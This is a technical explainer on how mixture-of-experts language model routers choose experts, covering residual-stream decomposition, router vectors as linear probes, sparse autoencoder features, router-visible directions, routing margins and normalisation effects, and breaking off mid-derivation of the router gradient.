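# Explaining why a mixture-of-experts router chose an expert, using features of the residual stream

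## Background: experts, routers and the residual stream

A mixture-of-experts language model is a transformer, the standard neural network for predicting text, that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In a "dense" transformer, every layer passes every token through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called the router that picks a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters without a matching rise in computation. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion per token (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). OLMoE-1B-7B, whose weights, code and training data are public, has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion per token (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*,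 2024).

Mixture of experts is now the usual design for large models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all mixtures of experts. They also show why the router's choice needs explaining. They plotted the top-scoring expert for each of 500 colons at all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times followed visibly different routes. The token is identical in all three cases, so the choice must depend on something about its context.

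### One token through one layer

A transformer carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, from its first layer to its last. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the stream, and nothing else changes it. The formulas below follow *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) but omit the layer index.

Attention acts first. A layer has a number of attention heads, each of which gathers information from the current token and earlier ones, and the layer adds their summed output to the stream $h$:

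$$h' = h + \text{attention output}$$

This is the step by which the surroundings of a colon get into the colon's own vector.

Next comes RMSNorm (root mean square normalisation), which brings the vector to a standard size:

$$x = \frac{\gamma \odot h'}{\mathrm{RMS}(h')}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h') = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} h_i'^2}$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions of the stream, $\gamma$ is a learned list of $D$ scaling factors, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The result $x$ is the router's input. The divisor depends on the whole vector, which makes it harder to split $x$ into parts.

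The router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert. The row $r_e$ is the router vector of expert $e$, and the expert's score, or router logit, is a dot product:

$$\ell_e = r_e \cdot x + b_e$$

Many models have no bias $b_e$. Li and colleagues call the rows routing weight vectors, while *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) calls them gate vectors.

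Top-$k$ selection then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest logits. Because there is no fixed threshold, a logit that gets an expert selected on one token can be too low on another. The quantity to explain is therefore the routing margin, which is the expert's logit minus the $k$-th largest logit among the other experts.

Each selected expert processes $x$, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the stream:

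$$h'' = h' + \sum_{e \in \text{top-}k} g_e\,E_e(x)$$

$$E_e(x) = W_e^{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_e^{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_e^{\text{up}}x\right)$$

The second line is the common "SwiGLU" form of an expert, in which SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function (gpt-oss-20b uses a variant). The weights $g_e$ come from a softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. gpt-oss-20b applies the softmax only to the four selected logits, so the weights add up to one. OLMoE-1B-7B applies it to all 64 logits and uses the eight values for the selected experts, which add up to less than one. The softmax preserves order, so this difference affects how strongly the experts contribute but not which experts the router selects.

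Ye and colleagues list the sizes below, together with the parameter counts. The last column is the product of layers, experts and dimensions.

| Model | Layers | Stream dimensions | Experts per layer | Selected | Parameters, total / active | Router weights, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 2,880 | 32 | 4 | 20.9B / 3.6B | 2.2M |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 2,048 | 64 | 8 | 6.9B / 1.3B | 2.1M |
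| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 128 | 8 | 30B / 3B | 12.6M |

The routers thus hold between about 0.01% and 0.04% of the parameters. Yet for each token at each layer, a router that picks 4 of 32 experts has 35,960 possible selections, and one that picks 8 of 64 has about 4.4 billion.

Since each layer only adds to the stream, one can write out what the stream contains when it reaches a given router. At layer $L$, counting from 1, it is

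$$h' = \text{token embedding} + \sum_{c=1}^{L}\text{attention output}_c + \sum_{c=1}^{L-1}\text{expert-layer output}_c$$

For the last router of gpt-oss-20b, this makes 48 terms: one embedding, 24 attention outputs and 23 outputs of earlier expert layers. Each attention output splits further into the outputs of its 64 heads, and each expert-layer output into those of the four experts that ran. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so every router logit splits into contributions from the same terms. All explanations of a router's choice by decomposition depend on this fact.

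### Embedding and unembedding

The first term in that sum comes from the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. A colon has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the embedding cannot explain why routers send the three kinds of colon to different experts. The difference has to come from attention, though later experts may amplify or transform it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and uses the unembedding matrix to predict the next token. Like the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix has one vector per vocabulary token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the normalised stream. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 entries, so each matrix holds about 0.58 billion numbers, which agrees with the 1.16 billion that OpenAI reports for both together.

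Researchers can use the embedding and unembedding matrices to interpret directions in the residual stream. Each matrix has a vector for every token, so a researcher can take the dot product of a direction with each of these vectors and list the tokens that score highest. The same method can be applied to a router vector, because it has as many dimensions as the stream. The embedding matrix relates a direction to input tokens, and the unembedding matrix relates it to tokens the model might output next.

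### Router vectors as probes without labels

A linear probe is a direction, found by training, whose dot product with an activation vector indicates whether some property is present. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method under this name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They took the activations $h_k$ of a layer in a fully or partly trained network and fitted a classifier of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k + b)$ to predict known labels, without affecting the network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, so the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth.

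Researchers now use probes on language models in much the same way. For example, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) fits probes to labelled activations of a frozen model to measure environmental, social and governance content in text. When the only classes are present and absent, a probe reduces to a single weight vector $w$ and the reading $w \cdot h$, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes for logistic regression.

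The router logit $r_e \cdot x + b_e$ is a linear probe on the residual stream, so a router with 32 rows is a set of 32 such probes. A softmax router has the same functional form as Alain and Bengio's classifier.

A probe and a router vector differ in where their weights come from. A researcher who trains a probe for French text picks examples of French and of other languages, and so knows what a high reading is supposed to mean. A router vector is trained without such labelled examples. Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE-1B-7B on the sum of three losses: the error in predicting the next token, a load-balancing loss (weight 0.01) that penalises sending too many tokens to the same experts, and a "z-loss" (weight 0.001) that penalises large router logits. None of these losses specifies which property of text a router vector should detect, so what it detects is a by-product of training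 that nobody knows in advance.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) derives the gradients and shows that, when an expert is selected, the prediction loss moves its router vector along the token's own input $x$. Training adds a multiple of $x$ if a higher score would have lowered the loss, and subtracts one if it would have raised the loss. Over many steps, the router vector becomes a weighted sum of the inputs sent to its expert. The prediction loss doesn't change the vectors of unselected experts, at least in models whose softmax covers only the selected logits. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the softmax denominator includes all 64 logits, so the loss still has a weaker effect on those vectors. The load-balancing loss moves every router vector on every token. A router vector therefore combines a component from its own expert's tokens with one from text in general,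 and only the first is of much use in explaining why the router chose that expert.

A second difference favours the router: we know that the model uses router logits, because it selects experts by them. A successful probe shows only that information is available in an activation, not that the network uses it. In Alain and Bengio's experiments with a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on randomly initialised layers cut the error from 8% to 2% before any training, when the network was not using that information. However, we still have to establish what a router vector means, whereas we know from the start what a probe's vector means.

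### Superposition and dictionary features

Looking at the $D$ coordinates of a router vector one at a time generally doesn't reveal its meaning. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that corresponds to a direction in the activation space. At most 2,880 directions can be mutually perpendicular in the stream of gpt-oss-20b. If the model represents more properties than that, some of their directions must overlap.

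In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. When all features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rarely active features are seldom active together, so the network gains more from storing them than it loses from their overlap. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but the broad idea has since become the standard working assumption.

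Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one of them picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's value. Only a nonlinear function can filter out some of this interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through several cases, the simplest of which has two sparse features sharing a single dimension. A ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

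This bears directly on routers, whose logits are linear readings. If the router's input is a sum of feature directions $w_i$ with values $f_i$, then

$$r_e \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(r_e \cdot w_i)$$

and every active feature contributes to the score unless its direction happens to be perpendicular to the router vector. The formula would be a complete explanation of the logit if one knew the $w_i$. In a trained model one does not.

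Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual way to estimate them. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the version that Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, apply to routers, it has two steps:

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}},\ s\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{pre}}$$

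The encoder computes one activation for each dictionary entry, keeps the $s$ largest and sets the rest to zero. (This $s$ has nothing to do with the number of experts selected.) The decoder multiplies each surviving activation $a_j$ by a fixed direction $d_j$, the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ between the original and the rebuilt vector. Each dictionary entry, with its activations and its direction, is a dictionary feature. The full account of an activation vector is then

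$$x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j a_j d_j + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. For OLMoE-1B-7B, Lasy and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 features with 32 active per token, on 100 million tokens per layer or thereabouts. For gpt-oss-20b they used existing dictionaries of 131,072 features with 64 or 128 active, some 45 times as many features as the stream has dimensions.

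An SAE needs no labels, which gives it an advantage over a probe when the property of interest is unknown. After training, a person or a language model labels a feature by looking at texts on which it is active and describing what they share. The SAE's dictionary is an estimate of the network's features, and Shi and colleagues collect several ways in which it can be wrong, such as splitting one feature into several entries. They also cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A readable description of a dictionary feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

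### Three questions about an expert

"Why does the model use this expert?" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

1. Why did this token, in this context, go to this expert?
2. What kinds of token does the expert receive in general?
3. What does the expert do with the tokens it receives?

Knowing what an expert does may not explain why the router chose it. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note that a selected expert's output may still be close to zero. To find out what experts do, they therefore ranked texts by the size of the expert's weighted output, $g_e\|E_e(x)\|$, instead of the router's score. They found that one expert in the last layer of OLMoE-1B-7B promotes closing brackets inside LaTeX formatting. This describes the expert's effect on the next token, but doesn't identify which part of the residual stream gave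 it a higher logit than competing experts. Ahrac and colleagues did find a link between routing and what happens inside the expert. In three models run on 1,000 Wikipedia titles, tokens with higher router scores also produced larger values at the input side of the selected expert.

Another reason a general description of what an expert receives doesn't explain a single choice is that some experts receive several unrelated kinds of text. Lasy and colleagues found such experts, including one that receives both C/C++ preprocessor directives and text about spices and herbs. A list of these kinds of text narrows down the possible reasons for sending a given token to the expert, but does not show which one applied. It also leaves out the competing experts.

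Splitting a router logit into contributions is meant to explain a single routing choice. But much of the evidence on whether people can understand those contributions comes from studies of what inputs experts generally receive, so it only indirectly supports conclusions about single choices.

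## What a router can read and what decides its choice

A list of contributions to a router logit can mislead even before its items are interpreted, because it can include contributions that don't affect the choice of experts. Most directions in the residual stream have no effect on a given router, and others raise or lower every expert's logit by the same amount, which leaves the choice unchanged. Because the router is linear, one can identify all of these directions exactly from its weights, without training anything.

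### Visible and invisible directions

Write $R$ for the router matrix, with one row for each of $N$ experts and one column for each of the $D$ stream dimensions, so that the logits are $Rx + b$. Suppose a vector $v$ is perpendicular to every router vector. Then $Rv = 0$, and adding any multiple of $v$ to the router's input leaves all $N$ logits unchanged. Ye and colleagues use this fact to split the input into two parts. They start from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the router matrix, which writes it as a product of three simpler matrices:

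$$R = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the stream, $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers (the singular values), and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of logits. The router measures its input along the $r$ directions in $V$, multiplies each measurement by its singular value, and uses $U$ to mix the results into $N$ logits. Here $r$ is the rank of $R$, which cannot exceed $N$ or $D$.

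Projecting the input onto those $r$ directions gives the router-visible part, and the rest is invisible to this router:

$$x_{\text{vis}} = VV^\top x, \qquad x_{\text{inv}} = x - VV^\top x$$

Since $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, $V^\top x_{\text{inv}} = V^\top x - V^\top x = 0$, and therefore $R\,x_{\text{inv}} = 0$. For example, a router with two experts and three dimensions might have the router vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. For the input $(3,1,7)$, the logits are 3 and 1. The visible part is $(3,1,0)$ and the invisible part is $(0,0,7)$. Replacing the 7 with 700 changes neither logit.

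A router with $N$ experts has at most $N$ visible directions. This is between 1.1% and 6.3% of all directions in the six models that Ye and colleagues studied. *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) lists the sizes of several larger models, and the last three rows below come from that list.

| Model | Experts per layer | Stream dimensions | Visible directions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% |
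| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 62 | 1,536 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 7,168 | 3.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 7,168 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 512 | 2,048 | 25% |

The last row shows that the architecture does not require the visible part to be tiny. The visible share grows with the ratio of experts to dimensions, and developers have been adding experts faster than dimensions.

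These percentages count directions, not how much of a given vector lies along them. A random vector in gpt-oss-20b would have about 1.1% of its squared length in the visible part, but activations in a trained model are not random and could have much more. The invisible part is invisible only to that one router. The selected experts process the whole of $x$, and routers in later layers have other visible directions. Ye and colleagues therefore call the visible part "control" and the invisible part "content".

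A router that reads only a few directions can still make fine distinctions between inputs. Wong and colleagues build routers as a product of two thin matrices, so that the rank is far below the number of experts, $N$. They prove that, for a fixed number of selected experts, a rank that grows only with the logarithm of $N$ is enough for every possible selection to have an input that produces it. In their experiments on memorising a synthetic phone book, with 192 experts and 128 dimensions, a router of rank 16 did as well as a standard one.

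A feature whose direction lies wholly in the invisible part contributes nothing to any of this router's logits, so it can't explain the choice, however strongly the two correlate. The router's linearity also limits the possible explanations, because only information that a linear map can extract affects the logits. Lasy and colleagues make this point in defence of using sparse autoencoders here.

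### Only differences between logits matter

Top-$k$ selection compares logits with each other. Adding 10 to all of them preserves their order, and the softmax weights stay the same too, because the common factor $e^{10}$ cancels. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, state the matching fact about the weights: adding one vector to every router vector leaves the routing probabilities unchanged. They therefore centre the router vectors by subtracting their mean:

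$$\tilde r_e = r_e - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Suppose an attention head contributes 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0 to the logits of four experts. Without centring, the head looks like a major reason for choosing any of them. Centring the router vectors changes its contributions to 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0, which shows that it had almost no influence on the choice. We should expect such cases in practice because the load-balancing loss moves all router vectors on every token and can give them a common component.

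Centring the logits has the same effect as centring the router vectors and any biases. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, centre the logits in Qwen3-30B-A3B by subtracting the mean of each token's 128 router logits from each of those logits.

Centring also removes one direction from the visible part. In the two-expert example, the centred vectors are $(0.5,-0.5,0)$ and $(-0.5,0.5,0)$, which lie on one line. The visible part $(3,1,0)$ is the sum of $(2,2,0)$, which raises both logits by 2, and $(1,-1,0)$. Only the second affects which expert the router chooses. In general, $N$ centred vectors span at most $N-1$ dimensions.

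*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) reports this rank for four models, with 16, 32, 62 and 64 experts. In each, it was one less than the number of experts, which is the maximum possible. When the researchers recomputed the choices from the centred visible part alone, they got exactly the original experts at every layer, and the models' loss did not change. Ye and colleagues apply the SVD to the uncentred matrix, so their visible part includes one direction that has no effect on the choice. This direction is only one of 32 to 128 dimensions, but it could hold a large share of the vector's length.

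### The routing margin

A centred logit shows how an expert compares with the average expert. Selection depends on a different comparison, between the expert and the competitor it has to beat. This is what the routing margin measures, and Lasy and colleagues write it as

$$m_e = \ell_e - \tau_e$$

where the threshold $\tau_e$ is the $k$-th largest logit among all the *other* experts. The router selects the expert if the margin is positive. Here are the margins for four experts when the router selects two:

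| Expert | Logit | Other logits | Threshold (second largest) | Margin | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.2, 4.0, 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| B | 4.2 | 5.0, 4.0, 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | yes |
| C | 4.0 | 5.0, 4.2, 1.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 | no |
| D | 1.0 | 5.0, 4.2, 4.0 | 4.2 | −3.2 | no |

Selected experts have the best unselected expert, C, as their rival. Unselected experts have the weakest selected one, B. If $q$ is the rival of expert $e$, the margin is

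$$m_e = (r_e - r_q)\cdot x + (b_e - b_q)$$

Anything that all router vectors share cancels in the difference, so the margin needs no separate centring. A term $c$ in the sum that makes up $x$ contributes $(r_e - r_q)\cdot c$ to the margin. These contributions explain why the router chose expert B over C, which can differ from an explanation based on B's logit alone. For example, if an attention head adds 0.5 to B's logit and 0.9 to C's, and B wins by 0.2, the head seems to be a reason for choosing B when only B's logit is considered, but it reduced B's margin over C by 0.4. Without the head, B would have won by 0.6.

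The formula holds for one rival at a time, and removing a large term can change the rival. If a term contributes 3.5 to C's logit and nothing to the others, it contributes −3.5 to B's margin. Without that term, B's margin would be 3.2 rather than the 3.7 its contribution implies, because C's logit would drop to 0.5 and D, with 1.0, would become the rival. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that their feature scores ignore such changes of threshold. The contributions account exactly for the margin the token had, but they only approximate what would happen without a term.

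Small margins also make it hard to single out one reason for a choice. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selected set of experts stays the same as long as every logit changes by less than half the gap between the $k$-th and the $(k+1)$-th largest. In the example the gap is 0.2, so changes below 0.1 cannot alter the set, but larger ones may. The last router of gpt-oss-20b receives a sum of 48 terms. If B beat C by 0.2 there, and ten of these terms each raised B's logit relative to C's by more than 0.2, removing any one of the ten would reverse the choice, so naming one of them as *the* reason would be arbitrary.

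When the gap between two experts' logits is very small, the text may contain no reason for the router's choice. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, note that near-ties, quantisation and the non-deterministic arithmetic of graphics processors occasionally flip a selection. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.03 apart, so a router that computes logits of that size in this format cannot reliably separate two experts whose logits are closer than that. An explanation of a routing choice should therefore include the size of the gap.

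### Normalisation and bias

So far $x$ has been the router's input after RMSNorm. The sum of attention and expert outputs, however, makes up the stream $h'$ *before* RMSNorm. Inserting the definition of RMSNorm into the logit gives

$$\ell_e = \frac{(\gamma \odot r_e)\cdot h'}{\mathrm{RMS}(h')} + b_e$$

The learned gain $\gamma$ is the same for every token, so it can be multiplied into the router vector. Xu and colleagues treat the gain in the same way, as a diagonal matrix multiplying the experts' input weights. Comparisons between a router vector and directions in the raw stream should therefore use $\gamma \odot r_e$, and these rescaled vectors span the visible directions of the raw stream. A dimension with a large router weight has little effect if its gain is close to zero.

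The divisor $\mathrm{RMS}(h')$ varies between tokens and depends on every dimension of the stream, including any the router can't read. But for any one token, it is a single positive number that is the same for every expert. If the router has no bias, doubling the divisor turns the logits 5.0, 4.2, 4.0 and 1.0 into 2.5, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5. The margins halve and the softmax weights become more even, but the router still chooses A and B. For a router without bias, one can therefore hold the divisor fixed at its actual value, split $h'$ into terms, and still get the correct signs for the margins.

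If the router adds a bias for each expert, the divisor can change which expert it chooses, because the divisor scales the dot product but not the bias. The router of gpt-oss-20b adds such a bias in OpenAI's reference code, as Nuriyev and Kulp describe it. For example, a router might choose between two experts whose dot products are 2.0 and 1.0 and whose biases are 0 and 0.6. The logits are 2.0 and 1.6, so it chooses the first expert. If the divisor doubles, the dot products halve, the logits become 1.0 and 1.1, and it chooses the second.

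Ye and colleagues write the logits as the product of the router matrix and the hidden state, without normalisation or bias, and conclude that only the visible part can causally influence the choice. That is correct for the normalised input $x$. In the raw stream of gpt-oss-20b, though, a large component in an invisible direction increases the divisor in the normalisation. This shrinks the visible part relative to the biases, which can change which expert the router chooses.

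The divisor's effect depends on how much it varies between tokens. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes extremely large activations on certain tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B. These activations enlarge the divisor, which makes those tokens' normalised values much smaller than they would otherwise be. In a model with router biases, one would expect the biases to decide the choice of expert most often on tokens like these.

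In some models, developers adjust a bias for each expert during training to even out how many tokens the experts receive. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) notes that top-$k$ selection then acts on the logit plus this bias, and that centring does not remove the differences between experts' biases. Part of the margin in such a model therefore reflects how busy the experts were in training, not the current token. If a router passes its logits through a nonlinear function before adding the bias, even adding the same amount to every logit can change the experts' order.

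### Large weights on large activations

Linear algebra is enough to determine which directions can affect a router's choice, but finding out which ones affect it most takes experiments. Ye and colleagues studied this in six models on about two million tokens of web text, and concluded that routers "amplify what is already loud" instead of combining many weak signals.

Their first piece of evidence is a correlation between the size of activations and the size of router weights. For each of the $D$ dimensions, they averaged the absolute activation over roughly 500,000 tokens and the absolute router weight over all experts. Within a layer, the two averages had a correlation of about 0.6 on average, ranging from 0.11 at layer 5 of GLM-4.5-Air to 0.87 at layer 37 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The correlation averaged 0.73 across the three layers listed for OLMoE-1B-7B and 0.43 across the six for gpt-oss-20b.

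Training could produce this pattern even if amplifying those dimensions serves no purpose. The prediction loss moves each expert's router vector along the inputs of the tokens sent to that expert, so dimensions with large activations receive large updates. The averages also don't show whether a dimension helps distinguish tokens or experts. An activation that is large but the same on every token acts as a fixed preference for some experts. If all experts have the same large weight on a dimension, that dimension adds equally to every logit and doesn't affect the choice.

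The dimensions with the largest average activations carry a lot of information about the router's choice. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to predict the router's first-choice expert from only the top 2% of dimensions by average activation, which is about 40 in OLMoE-1B-7B. The probe was right for 31% to 78% of tokens, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1% to 6% for probes on a random 2% of dimensions. Accuracy rose quickly with the number of dimensions and levelled off at around 2–5% of the total.

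The probes do not support Ye and colleagues' further claim that this small set of dimensions is "causally sufficient" to drive routing. A probe is a new classifier with its own weights, so it can use any correlation between its 40 inputs and the expert, including correlations with information that the router takes from the other 2,008 dimensions. The 40 dimensions also yield the wrong expert for a fifth to two-thirds of tokens, so they are not sufficient in the ordinary sense.

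A causal test would be easy, because the router is available and linear. One could keep the 40 dimensions, replace the other 98% with their average values, apply the actual router, and count how often its choice stays the same. One could also compute how much of the routing margin comes from the 40 dimensions for each token.

Labzin and colleagues tested how well a router's choice can be predicted from the directions along which the stream varies most. They found these directions by principal component analysis (PCA), kept as many as the centred router has dimensions, and trained a linear decoder to recover the router's logits from them. The decoder identified 80% of the selected experts in a Granite model, 67% in OLMoE, 59% in an IBM model with a shared expert, and 41% in Phi-tiny-MoE. The directions of greatest variance are not the same as the dimensions of greatest magnitude, but the results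 are similar. The prominent parts of the stream predict the router's choice fairly well, but a good part of the choice depends on less prominent parts.

### What the two parts predict

Ye and colleagues also trained probes on the visible and invisible parts separately, to predict the first-choice expert at the same layer and at the next one. The approximate accuracies were:

| Input to the probe | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
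|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Invisible part | 67% | 65–75% |

For a router without a bias, the visible part determines the logits exactly, so the algebra already establishes that it is causally sufficient. A linear probe could reach 100% by copying the router matrix. The paper presents its 99% as validation of causal sufficiency, but the figure instead confirms that the code works and that the probe trained well.

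The invisible part cannot directly affect the logits at this layer, yet it predicts the winner for 67% of tokens. It can do this because the two parts describe the same token in the same context and so share much of their information. The 67% is also a useful baseline for other probe results, since a part of the input with no direct influence on the choice predicts it about as well as the 2% probes do, though with far more dimensions.

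Ye and colleagues infer from the right-hand column that what drives routing at one layer becomes irrelevant at the next, while experts transform the content into the next control signal. The numbers are also consistent with a simpler explanation. Probes on the invisible part had about 1,500 to 4,000 dimensions, compared with 32 to 128 for the visible part, which may account for some of the difference. A component can also be invisible to one router and visible to the next without any transformation by experts, because the two routers have different vectors. And 35% is well above the 1–3% expected from guessing among 32 to 128 experts, so the visible part is still relevant one layer later.

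The same caution applies to the claim that the control signal "rotates". The invisible part has a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers (1 means the same direction), while the visible part changes much more. But each layer's visible part is a projection onto that layer's own router vectors, so if two routers' vectors pointed in unrelated directions, their visible parts would look dissimilar even if the stream had not changed between them.

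Further probes found that, in all six models, the language of the text, the identity of the token and its position were encoded mainly in the invisible part, especially in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that routing largely bypasses such surface features, and they then look for meaning in the sequence of experts a token visits. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that router logits reflect a token's function. They labelled passages of Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning as planning, execution, reflection and so on, and trained probes to predict the label of a single token. A probe on one router's 128 logits reached an F1 score of 0.608, compared with 0.658 for the full 2,048-dimensional stream at its best layer and 0.096 for always guessing the most common label.

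A token's identity can often be recovered from its routing. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a small network to guess a token from the experts that gpt-oss-20b had selected for it across all 24 layers, and the network was right 63.1% of the time. A transformer that received the selections for 32 consecutive tokens correctly identified 91.2% of the tokens.

The two findings are compatible because each router's choice can depend little on token identity while the choices of all 24 routers together still identify the token. Identifying one token among 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits of information, or about 0.7 bits per layer, and a selection of four experts out of 32 can carry up to 15 bits. Ye and colleagues also found that surface features are more visible to the first and last routers, so "the token was a colon" is a more plausible reason for a single choice there than in the middle of the model.

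### A shared pattern across layers

Labzin and colleagues tested whether the visible part changes in a different way at every layer, as one might expect if each router measures different directions. They used the four models above and text from Wikipedia, and described each token at each layer by its coordinates along the $N-1$ visible directions of the centred router. These coordinates are partly arbitrary, because rotating the axes (and the router's weights with them) changes no logit. The raw coordinates of two layers can therefore look unrelated even when the tokens form the same pattern in both.

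To remove this arbitrariness, they rotated each layer's set of points so that the same token ended up in nearly the same place at every layer, a technique known as Procrustes analysis. Writing $z_l$ for a token's aligned coordinates at layer $l$, they then fitted one linear rule for all layers of a model:

$$z_{l+1} \approx A z_l + c$$

The table shows how much of the variance in the next layer's coordinates each rule explained on new text. "No change" means predicting that $z_{l+1}$ equals $z_l$.

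| Model | One rule, unaligned | No change, aligned | One rule, aligned | Separate rule per layer, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| OLMoE | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-tiny-MoE | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| IBM shared-expert model | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

A single rule achieves 79–90% of what separate rules achieve. For OLMoE, it uses about 4,000 parameters instead of 60,500. Random rotations did not produce the effect, and mismatching the tokens between layers almost eliminated it.

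This changes the interpretation of the "rotating" control signal without contradicting the measurements. Much of the apparent rotation is a change of coordinates from one router to the next, and once that is accounted for, the visible part develops in a similar way throughout the model. This is also consistent with the 35% accuracy that Ye and colleagues found when predicting the next layer's expert. Their probes could learn a separate rule for each layer, so a lack of alignment did not limit their accuracy. Explaining half the variance of the next state isn't enough to identify the chosen expert among dozens when margins are small.

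When Labzin and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the PCA directions, the next layer's state was easier to predict, with 79–86% of the variance explained, compared with 37–54% for the visible part. But the PCA directions identified only 41–80% of the selected experts, while the visible part identified 99% or more, again almost by construction. So the stream as a whole changes smoothly with depth, but routers measure a less predictable part of it.

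To test whether the predicted states were good enough for the model to use, the researchers replaced the real routing states with predicted ones and measured the increase in the model's loss. Over layers 9 to 13 of Granite, the loss rose by 0.007 with the shared rule, 0.014 with the assumption of no change, and 0.112 without alignment. The shared rule beat the assumption of no change by only 16% in OLMoE and 6% in Phi-tiny-MoE, and it was not consistently better in the IBM model. Errors built up quickly when the researchers skipped several routers in a row.

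Averaging router weights across layers, or using the same weights at several layers, badly damaged the models, so the shared pattern does not extend to the routers' weights. A contribution to a routing margin therefore has to be computed with the router vectors of the layer being explained, even where a neighbouring layer's state would predict much of that layer's router input.

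## What the router weights alone show

Each expert's router vector is part of the model's weights, so one can study it without running the model. One way to interpret the vector is as a kind of summary of what its expert received in training, since gradient descent builds it from the inputs of past tokens. This leads to explanations of the form "this token resembles the ones that went to this expert before". Another way is to compare the vector with every token in the vocabulary and list the best matches.

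### The gradient on a router vector

Ahrac and colleagues use the chain rule to derive why the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ moves a selected expert's router vector along the token's own input $x$. The output of the expert layer is

$$y = \sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} g_j\,E_j(x)$$

The router vector $r_e$ affects the loss only through the logit $\ell_e = r_e \cdot x + b_e$, whose derivative with respect to $r_e$ is $x$. The gradient is therefore a number times $x$:

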